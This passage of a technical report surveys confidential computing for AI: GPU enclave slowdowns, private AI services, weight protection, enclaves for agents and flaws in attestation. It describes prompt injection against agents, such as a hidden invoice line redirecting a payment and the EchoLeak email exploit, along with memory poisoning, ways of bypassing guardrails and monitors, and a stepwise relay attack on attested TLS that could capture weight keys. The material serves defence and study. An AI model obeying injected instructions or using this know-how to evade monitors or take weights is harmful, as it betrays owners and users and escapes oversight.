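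The slowdown depends on how the model's owner divides the work among GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several GPUs, which must combine their partial results at each layer before continuing. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. Each GPU holds some of these networks and receives only the data meant for them. In data parallelism, different GPUs handle different requests. Tensor parallelism sends the most traffic over the encrypted links and usually slows down the most.

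Connecting several servers is harder still, because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the technique that lets a network card move data directly in and out of GPU memory. Data instead has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU. This is a particular problem for companies that process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, because they have to move the cache of intermediate results quickly between the two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown.

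The TDISP standard could remove the detour by letting an enclave bring a GPU or network card inside its boundary, with encryption built into the connection. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI services, says TDISP will solve the overhead problem once systems such as the Linux kernel support it. That may be right for the link between CPU and GPU, but TDISP would not remove the overhead of encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid also point out that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for the system they tested.

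### What the deployed services protect

Apple Private Cloud Compute, Google Private AI Compute and WhatsApp Private Processing mainly protect users' data. According to Gloria Z, the companies want to prove that they cannot see this data, so that users don't have to trust a promise not to collect it. The services work similarly, with end-to-end encryption to an attested enclave and public logs or source code that let outsiders check what the enclave is running. Apple and Google both mention enclave support on accelerators in their designs.

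This type of service has to stop the operator from singling out one user. The operator could send that person's requests to a compromised server while running uncompromised enclaves for everyone else. Gloria Z suggests hiding users' identities behind relays and publishing every software release, so that a version made for one target would be noticeable. All of the software also has to be measured. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised gaps in measurement in its audit of WhatsApp's service.

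Protecting the weights is a separate aim, and it matters most when one company owns the model and another runs the servers. Red Hat cites Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as a design that can protect a provider's weights in the cloud. Red Hat's work with Tinfoil aims to protect both weights and user data through mutual attestation, in which the model's provider checks the enclave before releasing the key and the user checks it before sending a prompt.

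Users of these services therefore need to check whether the attestation covers the model's weights, their messages or both. A company can protect its weights from a cloud operator and still read every prompt if encryption ends at its own web server. It can also keep users' messages private while hundreds of employees have access to the weights on other machines.

### How much speed is lost

In an early test on CPUs, Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues ran the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 entirely inside Intel SGX and TDX (*Fortify Your Foundations*, 2024). The models ran less than 10 per cent slower than with the same software running directly on the hardware. Earlier work had reported hundredfold slowdowns, so many designs had kept only part of a model in the enclave. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also reports losses below 10 per cent in CPU throughput (the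 number of tokens generated per second), in tests that included the 70-billion-parameter version. On an NVIDIA H100 GPU, throughput fell by 4 to 8 per cent, with smaller losses as batches (groups of requests processed together) and inputs grew.

Measurements published in 2026 differ much more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google's cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent relative to the slower, confidential result, which are losses of about 15 and 17.5 per cent from normal speed. The wait for an answer to begin was 21.8 per cent longer with the smaller model and 27.8 per cent longer with the larger one.

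Schambach and colleagues report an even larger throughput overhead on an H200, 62.8 per cent with one request at a time and 35.0 per cent with batches of 64. These percentages also seem to use the confidential run as the baseline, because the time between tokens rose by 35.2 per cent with batches of 64, which corresponds to a 26 per cent loss of speed. By the same reasoning, the loss with one request at a time was about 39 per cent.

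The table gives all the 2026 results as losses in speed compared with an ordinary virtual machine with the GPU's confidential mode switched off. All the CPUs used Intel TDX.

| Source | Model | GPUs | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
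| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 H200 | Batch of 1 | About 39% |
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 H200 | Batch of 64 | About 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), modified software | 4 B200s | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
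| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | 2.8% to 3.6% |

The B200 results suggest that software explains much of the spread. Asad and Grunseid used different models for their best and worst single-GPU results, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of software. But they also tested the main software change directly, and it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, and their best results come from software they modified. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* also claims 98 per cent of normal performance. A customer who installs standard software should probably plan for a much larger loss until they have tested their own model.

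Confidential mode can also make a server reach its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B while keeping a fixed number of requests in progress. In confidential mode, throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, when it reached 0.84 requests per second. Without confidential mode, it rose until there were about 40 and reached 1.01 requests per second. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity for similar servers and then testing with real traffic.

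### Where the time goes

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Most of the delay comes from communication, and on a single GPU much of it comes from the commands that the CPU sends. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, where commands travel over an encrypted channel. Their estimate of the added time per token step is

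$$\Delta t \approx n \times 12\ \mu\mathrm{s}$$

where $n$ is the number of commands in the step. In a test with eight requests at once, a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds corresponds to about 185 commands, roughly the number that the software was sending.

The formula gives a minimum. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, 181 commands added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds each. On a server with eight GPUs, the added time per command rose to about 31 microseconds. The remedy in every case is to record a sequence of commands in advance, as a CUDA graph, and launch it with one command. This cut the slowdown in the synthetic test from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

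Larger batches reduce the slowdown because the GPU does more work for each command. This fits Schambach and colleagues' results, where the slowdown shrank as the batch grew.

The second delay arises when the GPU returns a token. Normally the CPU collects the token while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, the software must wait for the copy through the bounce buffer, which leaves the GPU idle. With standard software, this reduced the share of time the GPU was busy from 74 to 57 per cent. Asad and Grunseid removed most of this delay by moving the copy to a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest.

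With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic adds overhead that these changes cannot remove. The overhead is highest while the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs exchange much more data then than when generating the answer. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight B200s, the performance loss was 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens, but only about 3 per cent for answers of 2,048. The slowdown should therefore be larger for a service that processes long documents and gives one-line replies than for one that writes essays.

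Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the slowdown. MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much speed on four B200s as on eight, and the four still delivered 94 per cent of the throughput of the eight. For this model, the extra GPUs added a lot of encrypted traffic.

Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds from CPU to GPU of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with about 52 normally. At those speeds, the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model at startup and runs it for weeks, but it would matter for one that keeps switching between models.

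Training also slows down because GPUs exchange data throughout. On eight B200s, it took 11 to 13 per cent longer in two of Asad and Grunseid's tests, and 24 per cent longer in a third that used lower-precision numbers. Their results don't cover training or inference across several servers, so the slowdown for the very largest models could be considerably greater.

### Is it worth it for a laboratory with its own servers?

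A laboratory that runs its own servers seems to gain little from hiding the weights from the operator, because it is the operator. It also writes the loader and decides which enclaves receive the key. If it trained the model outside an enclave, unencrypted copies already exist elsewhere. On this view, even if enclaves slow the model by only 3 per cent, they protect the weights in a place that a thief doesn't need to attack.

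Few people at a laboratory need to be able to copy a model's weights. An enclave can stop a rogue data-centre employee, or an intruder using an administrator's account, from reading the weights on the servers where the model runs. The copies on these servers are likely to be among the most exposed, because the servers answer requests from the public all day.

The laboratory also has to block its own access to the enclave. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, widely used software for managing cloud workloads, can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. The hardware allows this because the command arrives through an approved channel. Their system releases keys only to the attested application and disables tools that copy its memory. Gloria Z recommends removing remote login and other unnecessary features from the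 enclave's software.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a more ambitious arrangement for the most dangerous models, in which even the owner cannot access the weights directly. The laboratory would either train the model inside an enclave or destroy the unencrypted copies after preparing the encrypted version. This answers the objection about other copies, but it would be a heavy burden on researchers who need to study and modify the model. Training inside an enclave would also be slower, as described above.

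The case for enclaves is simpler on rented servers, where one company owns the model and another operates the hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises Confidential Bare Metal to developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) who want to use other companies' infrastructure. Without enclaves, such a developer has to rely on the operator's contracts and internal controls. A laboratory with its own servers may still want enclaves so that it can offer users evidence that its staff cannot read their conversations.

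## What does an enclave add to an AI agent?

An enclave can protect only the part of an agent's work that happens inside it. A model that answers single prompts is fairly easy to enclose, because only the prompt and the answer have to cross the boundary. An agent crosses it constantly, since it may read an email, query a model for the next step, hand part of the job to another agent and then send money, using its owner's credentials along the way.

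Forough and colleagues argue that agents differ from ordinary cloud services in how they decide what to do. An ordinary service follows code written in advance, which the data it processes does not change. In an agent, a language model chooses which tools to call, based on text that mixes the owner's instructions with documents and messages from strangers. An attacker who can write some of that text can hide instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. Their survey cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

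An agent's permissions are also vaguer than those of a payment program. The program accepts an amount and an account number through a fixed form, while many of an agent's limits are sentences in its instructions. Kurtz and Krawiecka add in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that every step of a long task may be authorised without anyone having approved the combined effect. For example, an agent allowed to read customer files and to post on a public forum could publish customer data.

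The enclave's measurement covers the software loaded at launch, but the agent then collects conversations, notes and retrieved documents that affect its later behaviour. An attacker who gets a false note into that memory can change the agent's behaviour without changing the measurement. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) treats this as the old problem of tampering with a data store that has no integrity protection.

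Delegation makes things even harder because an agent often passes on a job in words, which the next agent may misread or alter, whereas an ordinary service can pass on a token that lists exact permissions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that an organisation receiving a request should check the calling agent's model, tools and standing instructions against approved versions. That should catch a swapped model, but it would not show that the request still matches what the user originally wanted. Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism that does.

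### Who can read what when an agent pays a bill

Suppose a small business runs an agent in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server and asks it to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent uses another company's model over the internet and pays through an outside payment service. The enclave contains the agent's program, working memory and credentials, and a component that checks outgoing calls against the business's rules. All connections are encrypted.

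| Hop | What the host can see | Who else can read the content |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sends the request to the attested enclave | Timing and size | Nobody |
| The agent fetches the invoice from a mailbox | The mail service's address, timing and size | The mail service and the supplier |
| The agent loads its notes from the host's disk | Encrypted files and when they change | Nobody |
| The agent asks the remote model what to do | The model provider's address, timing and size | The model provider, which reads the whole prompt |
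| The agent instructs the payment service | The payment service's address, timing and size | The payment service, which reads the payee, the amount and the authorisation |
| The agent reports back to the owner | Timing and size | Nobody |

Even when an agent runs in an enclave, the model provider sees its prompts, as in Gloria Z's example of the personal agent. The owner can send the provider less information or choose one that runs its model in its own attested enclave.

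The payment credential should not be in the prompt. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends that the agent only name the connection it wants to use, while separate software adds the credential and makes the call. In a test in the researchers' own cloud account, the agent completed an authenticated request without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated addresses received no credential. In the invoice example, the separate software would also have to run in an enclave, because otherwise the host could read the credential there.

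The payment authorisation needs its own limits because it leaves the enclave. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) notes that rules about which tools an agent may call do not control what a signed payment credential permits afterwards. One approach is the Agent Payments Protocol, which gives agents signed, expiring permissions for narrowly defined actions, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026). For payments from cryptocurrency wallets, *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proves that the signed object must restrict the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. Without those limits, someone could use a genuine signature to take far more than the invoice amount.

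Suppose the invoice contains a hidden line telling the agent to pay a different account. The enclave decrypts the invoice correctly, the model follows the instruction, and the payment service receives a properly authenticated request. The attestation report remains valid throughout. *Ring-0 by Default* calls this a confused deputy, a program that an outsider induces to use authority someone else gave it.

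The enclave kept the host out, but it did not limit the agent to its job. In this case a simple rule would help, such as allowing payments only to accounts the owner has already approved. Someone has to write that rule before the enclave can protect it from the host.

### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that combines an enclave with rules of this kind. Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and connects it to an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. The agents share a machine because each confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests, and AMD SEV-SNP supports only about 500 on one server.

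The design keeps the agents apart using SEV-SNP's privilege levels, which divide up the inside of a virtual machine. A small monitor runs at the most privileged level and measures the other software as it loads. The next level holds the platform and an orchestrator, which launches agents and checks their calls. The agents and the model server run at the lowest of the three levels, each in its own region of memory. Agents cannot use the network or disk directly, so every message to a tool or another agent must go through the more privileged software.

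The virtual machine and the GPU authenticate each other before they exchange data. When users first connect, they send a random number, and AMD's security processor signs a report containing that number, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key. This ties both pieces of hardware to the encrypted channel the user is about to open.

Measuring everything again for each request would be slow, because attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega therefore stores these measurements and, for each request, measures only the user's input, the policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. They used an automated prover to verify that a valid report means a genuine Omega instance produced the result, assuming that the hardware's attestation works and that the link to the registry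 of agents and models is secure.

An agent's long-term memory has to be stored on a disk that the host controls. Omega encrypts each entry and attaches a number from a counter that only goes up, so it can detect when an entry has been replaced with an old copy. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) illustrates the risk without such protection. If a one-time-password program in a TEE keeps its counter in untrusted storage, an attacker can make it issue the same password twice. Omega also keeps a tamper-evident log of agents' actions and policy decisions, and it sends the user the relevant part with each result.

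### What Omega's policies stop

A policy can limit which servers and tools an agent calls, with what arguments and how often. For example, it could allow at most one purchase, from a listed shop. The orchestrator checks the policy outside the agent, so an injected instruction cannot make the agent switch the check off.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on the protocol that connects agents to tools. They used five kinds of attack, including stealing data, repeating a purchase and using forbidden tools. The attacks succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts without the policies and in none with them. However, the result for one kind of attack, which increased the amount of a transfer the user had requested, depends on the user refusing to confirm the suspicious action.

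These results are good, but the researchers wrote the attacks, built mock tools for them and matched each attack with a policy. The test therefore does not measure how well an ordinary owner's rules would handle something unexpected. Forough and colleagues describe the same test as showing that attackers can easily impersonate tool servers when there is no attestation, but Bodea and colleagues left such attacks out because, they say, Omega's design already prevents them.

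The policies also only partly restored the agent's ability to make the correct tool call. With the largest of the three models tested, the agent did so for 99 per cent of normal prompts. This fell to 71.2 per cent when the text contained a malicious instruction, and rose only to 81 per cent with the policy switched on. For the smallest model, the figures were 76, 18.3 and 27.3 per cent. The error message after a blocked call sometimes helped the model correct itself, but often the model remained misled.

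### Speed, density and an untested part

Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with three ways of giving each agent its own environment. A container is a lightweight package that shares the machine's operating system, and is the usual choice when the agent doesn't need protection from the host. The containers and ordinary virtual machines used the GPU without its confidential mode.

| Measure | Against containers | Against ordinary virtual machines | Against separate confidential virtual machines |
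|---|---|---|---|
| Time per turn of the agent's work | 36% longer on average | 7% longer on average | 5% to 20% shorter |
| Start-up | 3.3 times slower | 65 times faster | 181 times faster |
| Peak memory with idle agents | 1.54 GiB more | 5.66 times less | 10.55 times less |

Messages between two agents also travelled three to seven times faster, because agents in the same virtual machine can use shared memory instead of a network protocol. In a simulation with 64 servers and 10,000 agents, the slowest 1 per cent of requests waited 38 seconds or more to be scheduled on separate confidential virtual machines. Omega reduced that figure by a factor of about 20.

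The Omega paper says the system matches the performance of non-confidential systems. That is fair for model throughput, which differed by less than 3 per cent, but not for the comparison with containers, where the gap was 36 per cent. The reported timings also exclude the time spent calculating measurements.

A bigger problem is that the prototype ran without the privilege levels or the measured boot. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 per cent to response time, which seems plausible. But the privilege levels are supposed to protect the policy checks from a malicious agent, and the experiments did not test whether they would. Sharing one virtual machine also makes a flaw in the common software more serious, because it could expose every agent inside. Omega is not designed to resist physical or side-channel attacks.

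### Proving that a safety filter ran

A user may trust the cloud company more than the agent's developer. The developer could advertise a guardrail (a filter that checks the agent's messages or actions) but not run it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to make such cheating detectable.

The enclave starts with a public program that contains the guardrail and handles everything going in and out of the agent. The hardware measures this program. The developer then loads the private agent, which stays outside the measurement so that its design can remain secret. For each user input $x$ and response $r$, the program computes the hash

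$$d = H(x, r)$$

and asks the TEE to include $d$ in a signed report. The user checks the report against the published program and recomputes the hash. If everything matches, the published guardrail program handled that input and produced that response.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The checks caught every attempt to change the guardrail's code, the report or the response. Guardrail checks and responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer with the enclave, and producing a report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave must keep the guardrail's whole software environment in memory.

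Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail to find harmful answers that it lets through. If the public program has a security flaw, the unmeasured agent might bypass the guardrail completely. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer at that stage, not executable code.

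In Jin and colleagues' test setup, the program inside the enclave also relied on an outside service to run Llama Guard. The attestation report could therefore prove what the program was written to do with Llama Guard's verdict, but not how the service reached that verdict. Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust such services. The system also lets the developer see both users' messages and the replies.

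### Attesting what an agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "attestation" to behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, is meant for shared research computers, where an agent inherits all of its user's permissions. An agent analysing genetic data for one project may therefore be able to open files from two others, and a hijacked agent can do so without breaking any access rule.

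AEGIS gives each job a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data it should need. The profile is tied to the job's number in the scheduler, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one. A monitor in each machine's operating system records the agent's actions and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. If the agent goes outside the job's profile, the verifier can have the job slowed, suspended or stopped. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one leaving data in a shared folder for another to send out.

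The researchers ran four attacks on real hardware, three times each, and the system detected all of them. Detection took about half a second, mostly because each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. By then, the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That would be a trivial loss from a large dataset, but is enough to hold a password or an access key.

In separate controlled tests, the best alternatives caught two of the four attacks. AEGIS caught three without its optional list of known injection patterns and all four with it. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, a small sample. Li, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS depends on the quality of its profiles, because it does not treat an action as a violation if a profile wrongly permits it.

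AEGIS does not use a hardware enclave. It relies on the operating system, the scheduler and the people who run them, so a malicious host could falsify the evidence. Enclaves are designed to avoid most of that reliance. Moving the agent into a confidential virtual machine would stop a monitor on the host from seeing most of what the agent did, so the monitor would have to move inside too and become part of the measured software. A remote user could then check that the monitor was present, and the host could not change the monitor's rules without being detected.

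### Threats that remain for enclosed agents

Forough and colleagues divide attackers into four groups: outsiders who plant malicious content, other customers on the same machine, the infrastructure's operator, and compromised agents in the same workflow. Confidential computing mainly defends against the operator. It gives some protection from other customers, although side channels remain. It can also authenticate other agents, but a compromised agent may authenticate correctly and then send false information.

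Attestation does not make the output of tools or models true either. A search tool can pass attestation and return a web page full of false claims. If someone poisoned a model during training, the enclave will measure it accurately and run it unchanged. Attestation can still help a user identify where a bad answer came from.

An agent's traffic also reveals more than a chatbot's. In the invoice example, the host never sees the payee or the amount, but can see that the agent contacted a mail service, a model and then a payment service. Forough and colleagues warn that such patterns can expose a company's business processes or the existence of a sensitive task.

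Existing systems protect persistent memory and delegation poorly. Of the seven systems the survey compares, only one fully protects the confidentiality of agents' memory, and none fully provides freshness or resistance to side channels. Omega has a counter, but the survey rates its freshness as only partial because messages passed along chains of agents must also be fresh. According to the survey, nobody has yet built a shared memory store that runs in an enclave and requires attestation for every retrieval.

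Outsiders who plant instructions call for changes to the agent's own design. *L3M* (2026) describes a quarantined reader for an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. The main agent never reads a report. It starts a temporary agent with no access to the project's files or the network, asks it one question about the report, and accepts only one of three fixed answers. Each report can then pass the main agent at most

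$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

of information, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. A malicious report can still cause a wrong answer, but it cannot give the main agent new instructions. The protection disappears if the main agent also opens the report itself.

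## What does an attestation prove, and when does it mislead?

An attestation report has three parts that matter most to a verifier: the enclave's measurement $m$, the platform's firmware version $v$, and a short field $d$ that the software inside the enclave fills in. The attestation key $K$ signs them together:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_K(m \parallel v \parallel d)$$

The field $d$ usually holds the verifier's random number, often with a hash of the enclave's public key. If the signature and certificates are valid, the verifier knows that a vendor-certified key recently signed this measurement, firmware version and random number. As long as nobody has stolen the key or found a way to forge reports, the verifier can also conclude that a genuine chip with that firmware started an enclave with that software.

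The hardware guarantees much less about $d$. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point out that AMD's firmware copies this field into the report without interpreting it. A valid report can therefore contain a public key without showing how the enclave generated it or whether someone else has the matching private key. The report also does not show who has physical access to the machine or what else is running on it.

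### Settings outside the measurement

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AI to summarise messages that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, is not supposed to be able to read. It runs on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Hess, Hussain and colleagues audited it for Trail of Bits before launch and found 28 issues (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, 2025). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 8 as high severity, 4 as medium, 4 as low and 12 as informational.

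Two of the findings concerned inputs that the measurement left out. The first was a set of environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start), which the system loaded after the hardware had taken the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious Meta employee could have used the variable LD_PRELOAD to make the enclave load extra code. That code could have sent every message to a secret server while the attestation report remained valid.

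Meta now restricts the characters these environment variables can contain and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. The measurement still excludes the variables, so users depend on this check to catch every harmful setting.

The second unmeasured input was the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware the machine has. A malicious hypervisor could have added fake devices to the tables, listed as having access to any part of memory. The confidential virtual machine would have granted that access when it read the tables at startup, exposing messages and encryption keys. Meta wrote its own bootloader to verify the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

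Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed 4 before launch. It left the other 8, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and gave its reasons for each. A separate audit by NCC Group, another security firm, listed 21 issues, according to Heise's *Writing Help*, though the two lists may overlap. Trail of Bits attributes the issues it found to mistakes in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in TEEs, and thinks tests with malicious inputs and misbehaving components would have caught many of them.

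Other developers have made similar mistakes. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed that its Contrast software, which runs applications in confidential virtual machines, generated policies that did not detect every substituted software image. Sardar and colleagues list the flaw's severity as between 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale.

A complete launch measurement can also become outdated while the enclave runs. Gloria Z warns that an attacker who compromises the operating system's kernel after startup can replace programs or edit settings. Tinfoil reduces this risk by including a configuration file in the measurement and first running a small program that enforces the file. That program also collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report.

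A hash of a model's weights has to cover their order and arrangement as well as their values, because the same six numbers can form a two-by-three matrix or a three-by-two one. The software may also convert the weights to a lower precision while loading them, and a hash computed before that conversion doesn't fully describe the model that answers users. Gloria Z notes that a badly designed scheme could give two quite different models the same hash, even if the hash function is sound.

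### Connecting the hash to readable code

A user who receives the expected measurement still has to find out what the measured program does. Publishing the source code helps only if outsiders can confirm that the company built the program from that code.

A reproducible build lets outsiders check that the attested program was built from the source code. The developers fix the exact version of every compiler, library and build script, and remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date. Anyone can then compile the source into a bit-for-bit identical program and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation report. Full reproducibility is still unusual. Meta has made progress, but Trail of Bits says outside researchers still have difficulty reproducing WhatsApp's enclave software.

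A common alternative is a trusted builder such as GitHub Actions, an online service that compiles the code and signs a statement of which source it used. Users must then trust that service instead of checking the build themselves. Both methods are harder to use for AI services, because companies often keep their inference code secret.

A transparency log deals with the possibility that a company publishes one version and runs another for a particular user. It is a public list that allows new entries but makes changes to old ones detectable. Such logs commonly arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so that a short proof can show that an entry is present. For a log with $n$ entries, the proof needs about

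$$\log_2 n$$

hashes, or 20 for a million entries. WhatsApp's app checks the enclave's measurement against an outside record when it connects, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The audit by NCC Group (2025) also covered log proofs for the standing prompts given to the language models, since these can change a model's behaviour as much as the code can.

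A log makes secret versions harder to use but doesn't show that the published ones are safe. If a company properly logs a version with a hidden flaw and releases it to everyone, every user's check succeeds. Someone has to examine the new version to find the flaw, and by then it may already have exposed people's messages.

Software logs also don't reveal some ways of singling out users. Two of the medium-severity issues in the WhatsApp audit involved encryption key changes that could identify a user. An operator who gives one person a different key can recognise that person's requests, even if the enclave runs the published software.

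### A genuine report from the wrong machine

The WhatsApp audit also found that attestation reports did not include a random number from the user. An attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown users the old report indefinitely. Meta now includes in each report the random number that the app sends when it opens a connection. This stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but not from forwarding the number to a genuine enclave and obtaining a new report.

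The connection uses TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this process, so the client can check what software is at the other end.

In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the client to a compromised machine. That machine may still produce a valid report, because attestation identifies the software, not the location. The blog post *Move fast, make shit* points out that a cloud provider decides which machine runs each job. A provider that has extracted the secrets of just one machine can send a chosen customer's work there.

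In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker's computer, which obtains a report from a genuine enclave elsewhere and passes it on. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has studied both relay and diversion attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes his latest research mainly as work on diversion, but the seven binding methods it reports on were tested against relay attacks.

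A binding method specifies what goes in the field $d$ to tie the report to the connection. The table combines the list of methods in Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, with the researchers' later information about which systems use each one.

| Method | What goes in the report | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS random number | Meta's system, as listed in July 2026 |
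| 2 | A separate random number for attestation | No system named |
| 3 | A value derived from the client's opening message | No system named |
| 4 | The server's public key | No system named |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together | No system named |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | A proposed internet standard, since withdrawn |

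The researchers tested the methods with ProVerif, a program that treats cryptographic operations as abstract symbols and searches for attacks by someone who controls the network. They also assumed that the attacker might learn the enclave's private TLS key. The property they wanted was

$$\text{Client}(e, x) \land \text{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

If a client and an enclave complete a connection using the same report $e$, their secret keys $x$ and $y$ must be identical. A relay violates this requirement because the attacker has one connection to the client and another to the enclave, each with its own key.

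Sardar and colleagues checked this property for three secrets: the value the two sides first agree on, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the key that encrypts the client's data afterwards. Only the last protects what the user sends, and none of the seven methods tied the report to it. All seven send the report during the handshake, which the researchers call intra-handshake attestation, while the final key depends on messages up to the end of the server's part. Their model starts from a version of the protocol in which diversion is already fixed, so fixing diversion does not stop the relay. The model covers connections in which only the server proves its identity.

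An attack on method 6 works as follows.

1. The client connects to the attacker and sends a random number.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine enclave, forwards the number, and receives a new report containing the enclave's public key.
3. The attacker sends this report to the client and uses a stolen copy of the enclave's private key to complete the handshake.
4. The client finds a valid report, the right random number and the right public key. It then sends its data to the attacker, which could include the decryption key for a model's weights.

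The third step requires the private key, which should stay inside the enclave. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government vulnerability database's entry for this flaw, an attacker might extract the key through physical access or side channels. A bug in the enclave's software could also leak it. Poor random numbers could expose it too, because some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that this broke any particular attested TLS system.

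An attacker who steals the key has already broken part of the enclave's protection, but the relay can prolong the damage from that one theft. A stolen TLS session key normally exposes only one session, while a relay lets an attacker with the enclave's longer-lived key intercept new users' connections for as long as the enclave keeps using that key.

*TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes its own defence, rates the risk lower. It argues that robust versions of attested TLS put the server's certificate in the attestation report and that, under its assumptions, only a physical attack can leak a key. The disagreement is mostly about whether keys can leak in other ways. If a software bug or side channel can expose a key, including the certificate in the report does not help.

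OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and describes the attack as complex and requiring local access. Sardar and colleagues compare this with 5.3 for BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD's memory protection, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But the scores don't settle whether it is, because chip vendors exclude many physical attacks from their threat models and the same comparison includes serious attacks with no score. Some of the later advisories also concern ordinary bugs, such as one that let Cocos AI accept reports from AMD machines with the field $d$ empty.

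### How vendors and the IETF responded

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025 and received an acknowledgement that December. CVE-2026-33697, published in March 2026, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The Cocos AI developers had redesigned their attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the flaw remained. At publication, NVD listed precautions such as keeping firmware up to date and checking every field in the attestation report, but no patch.

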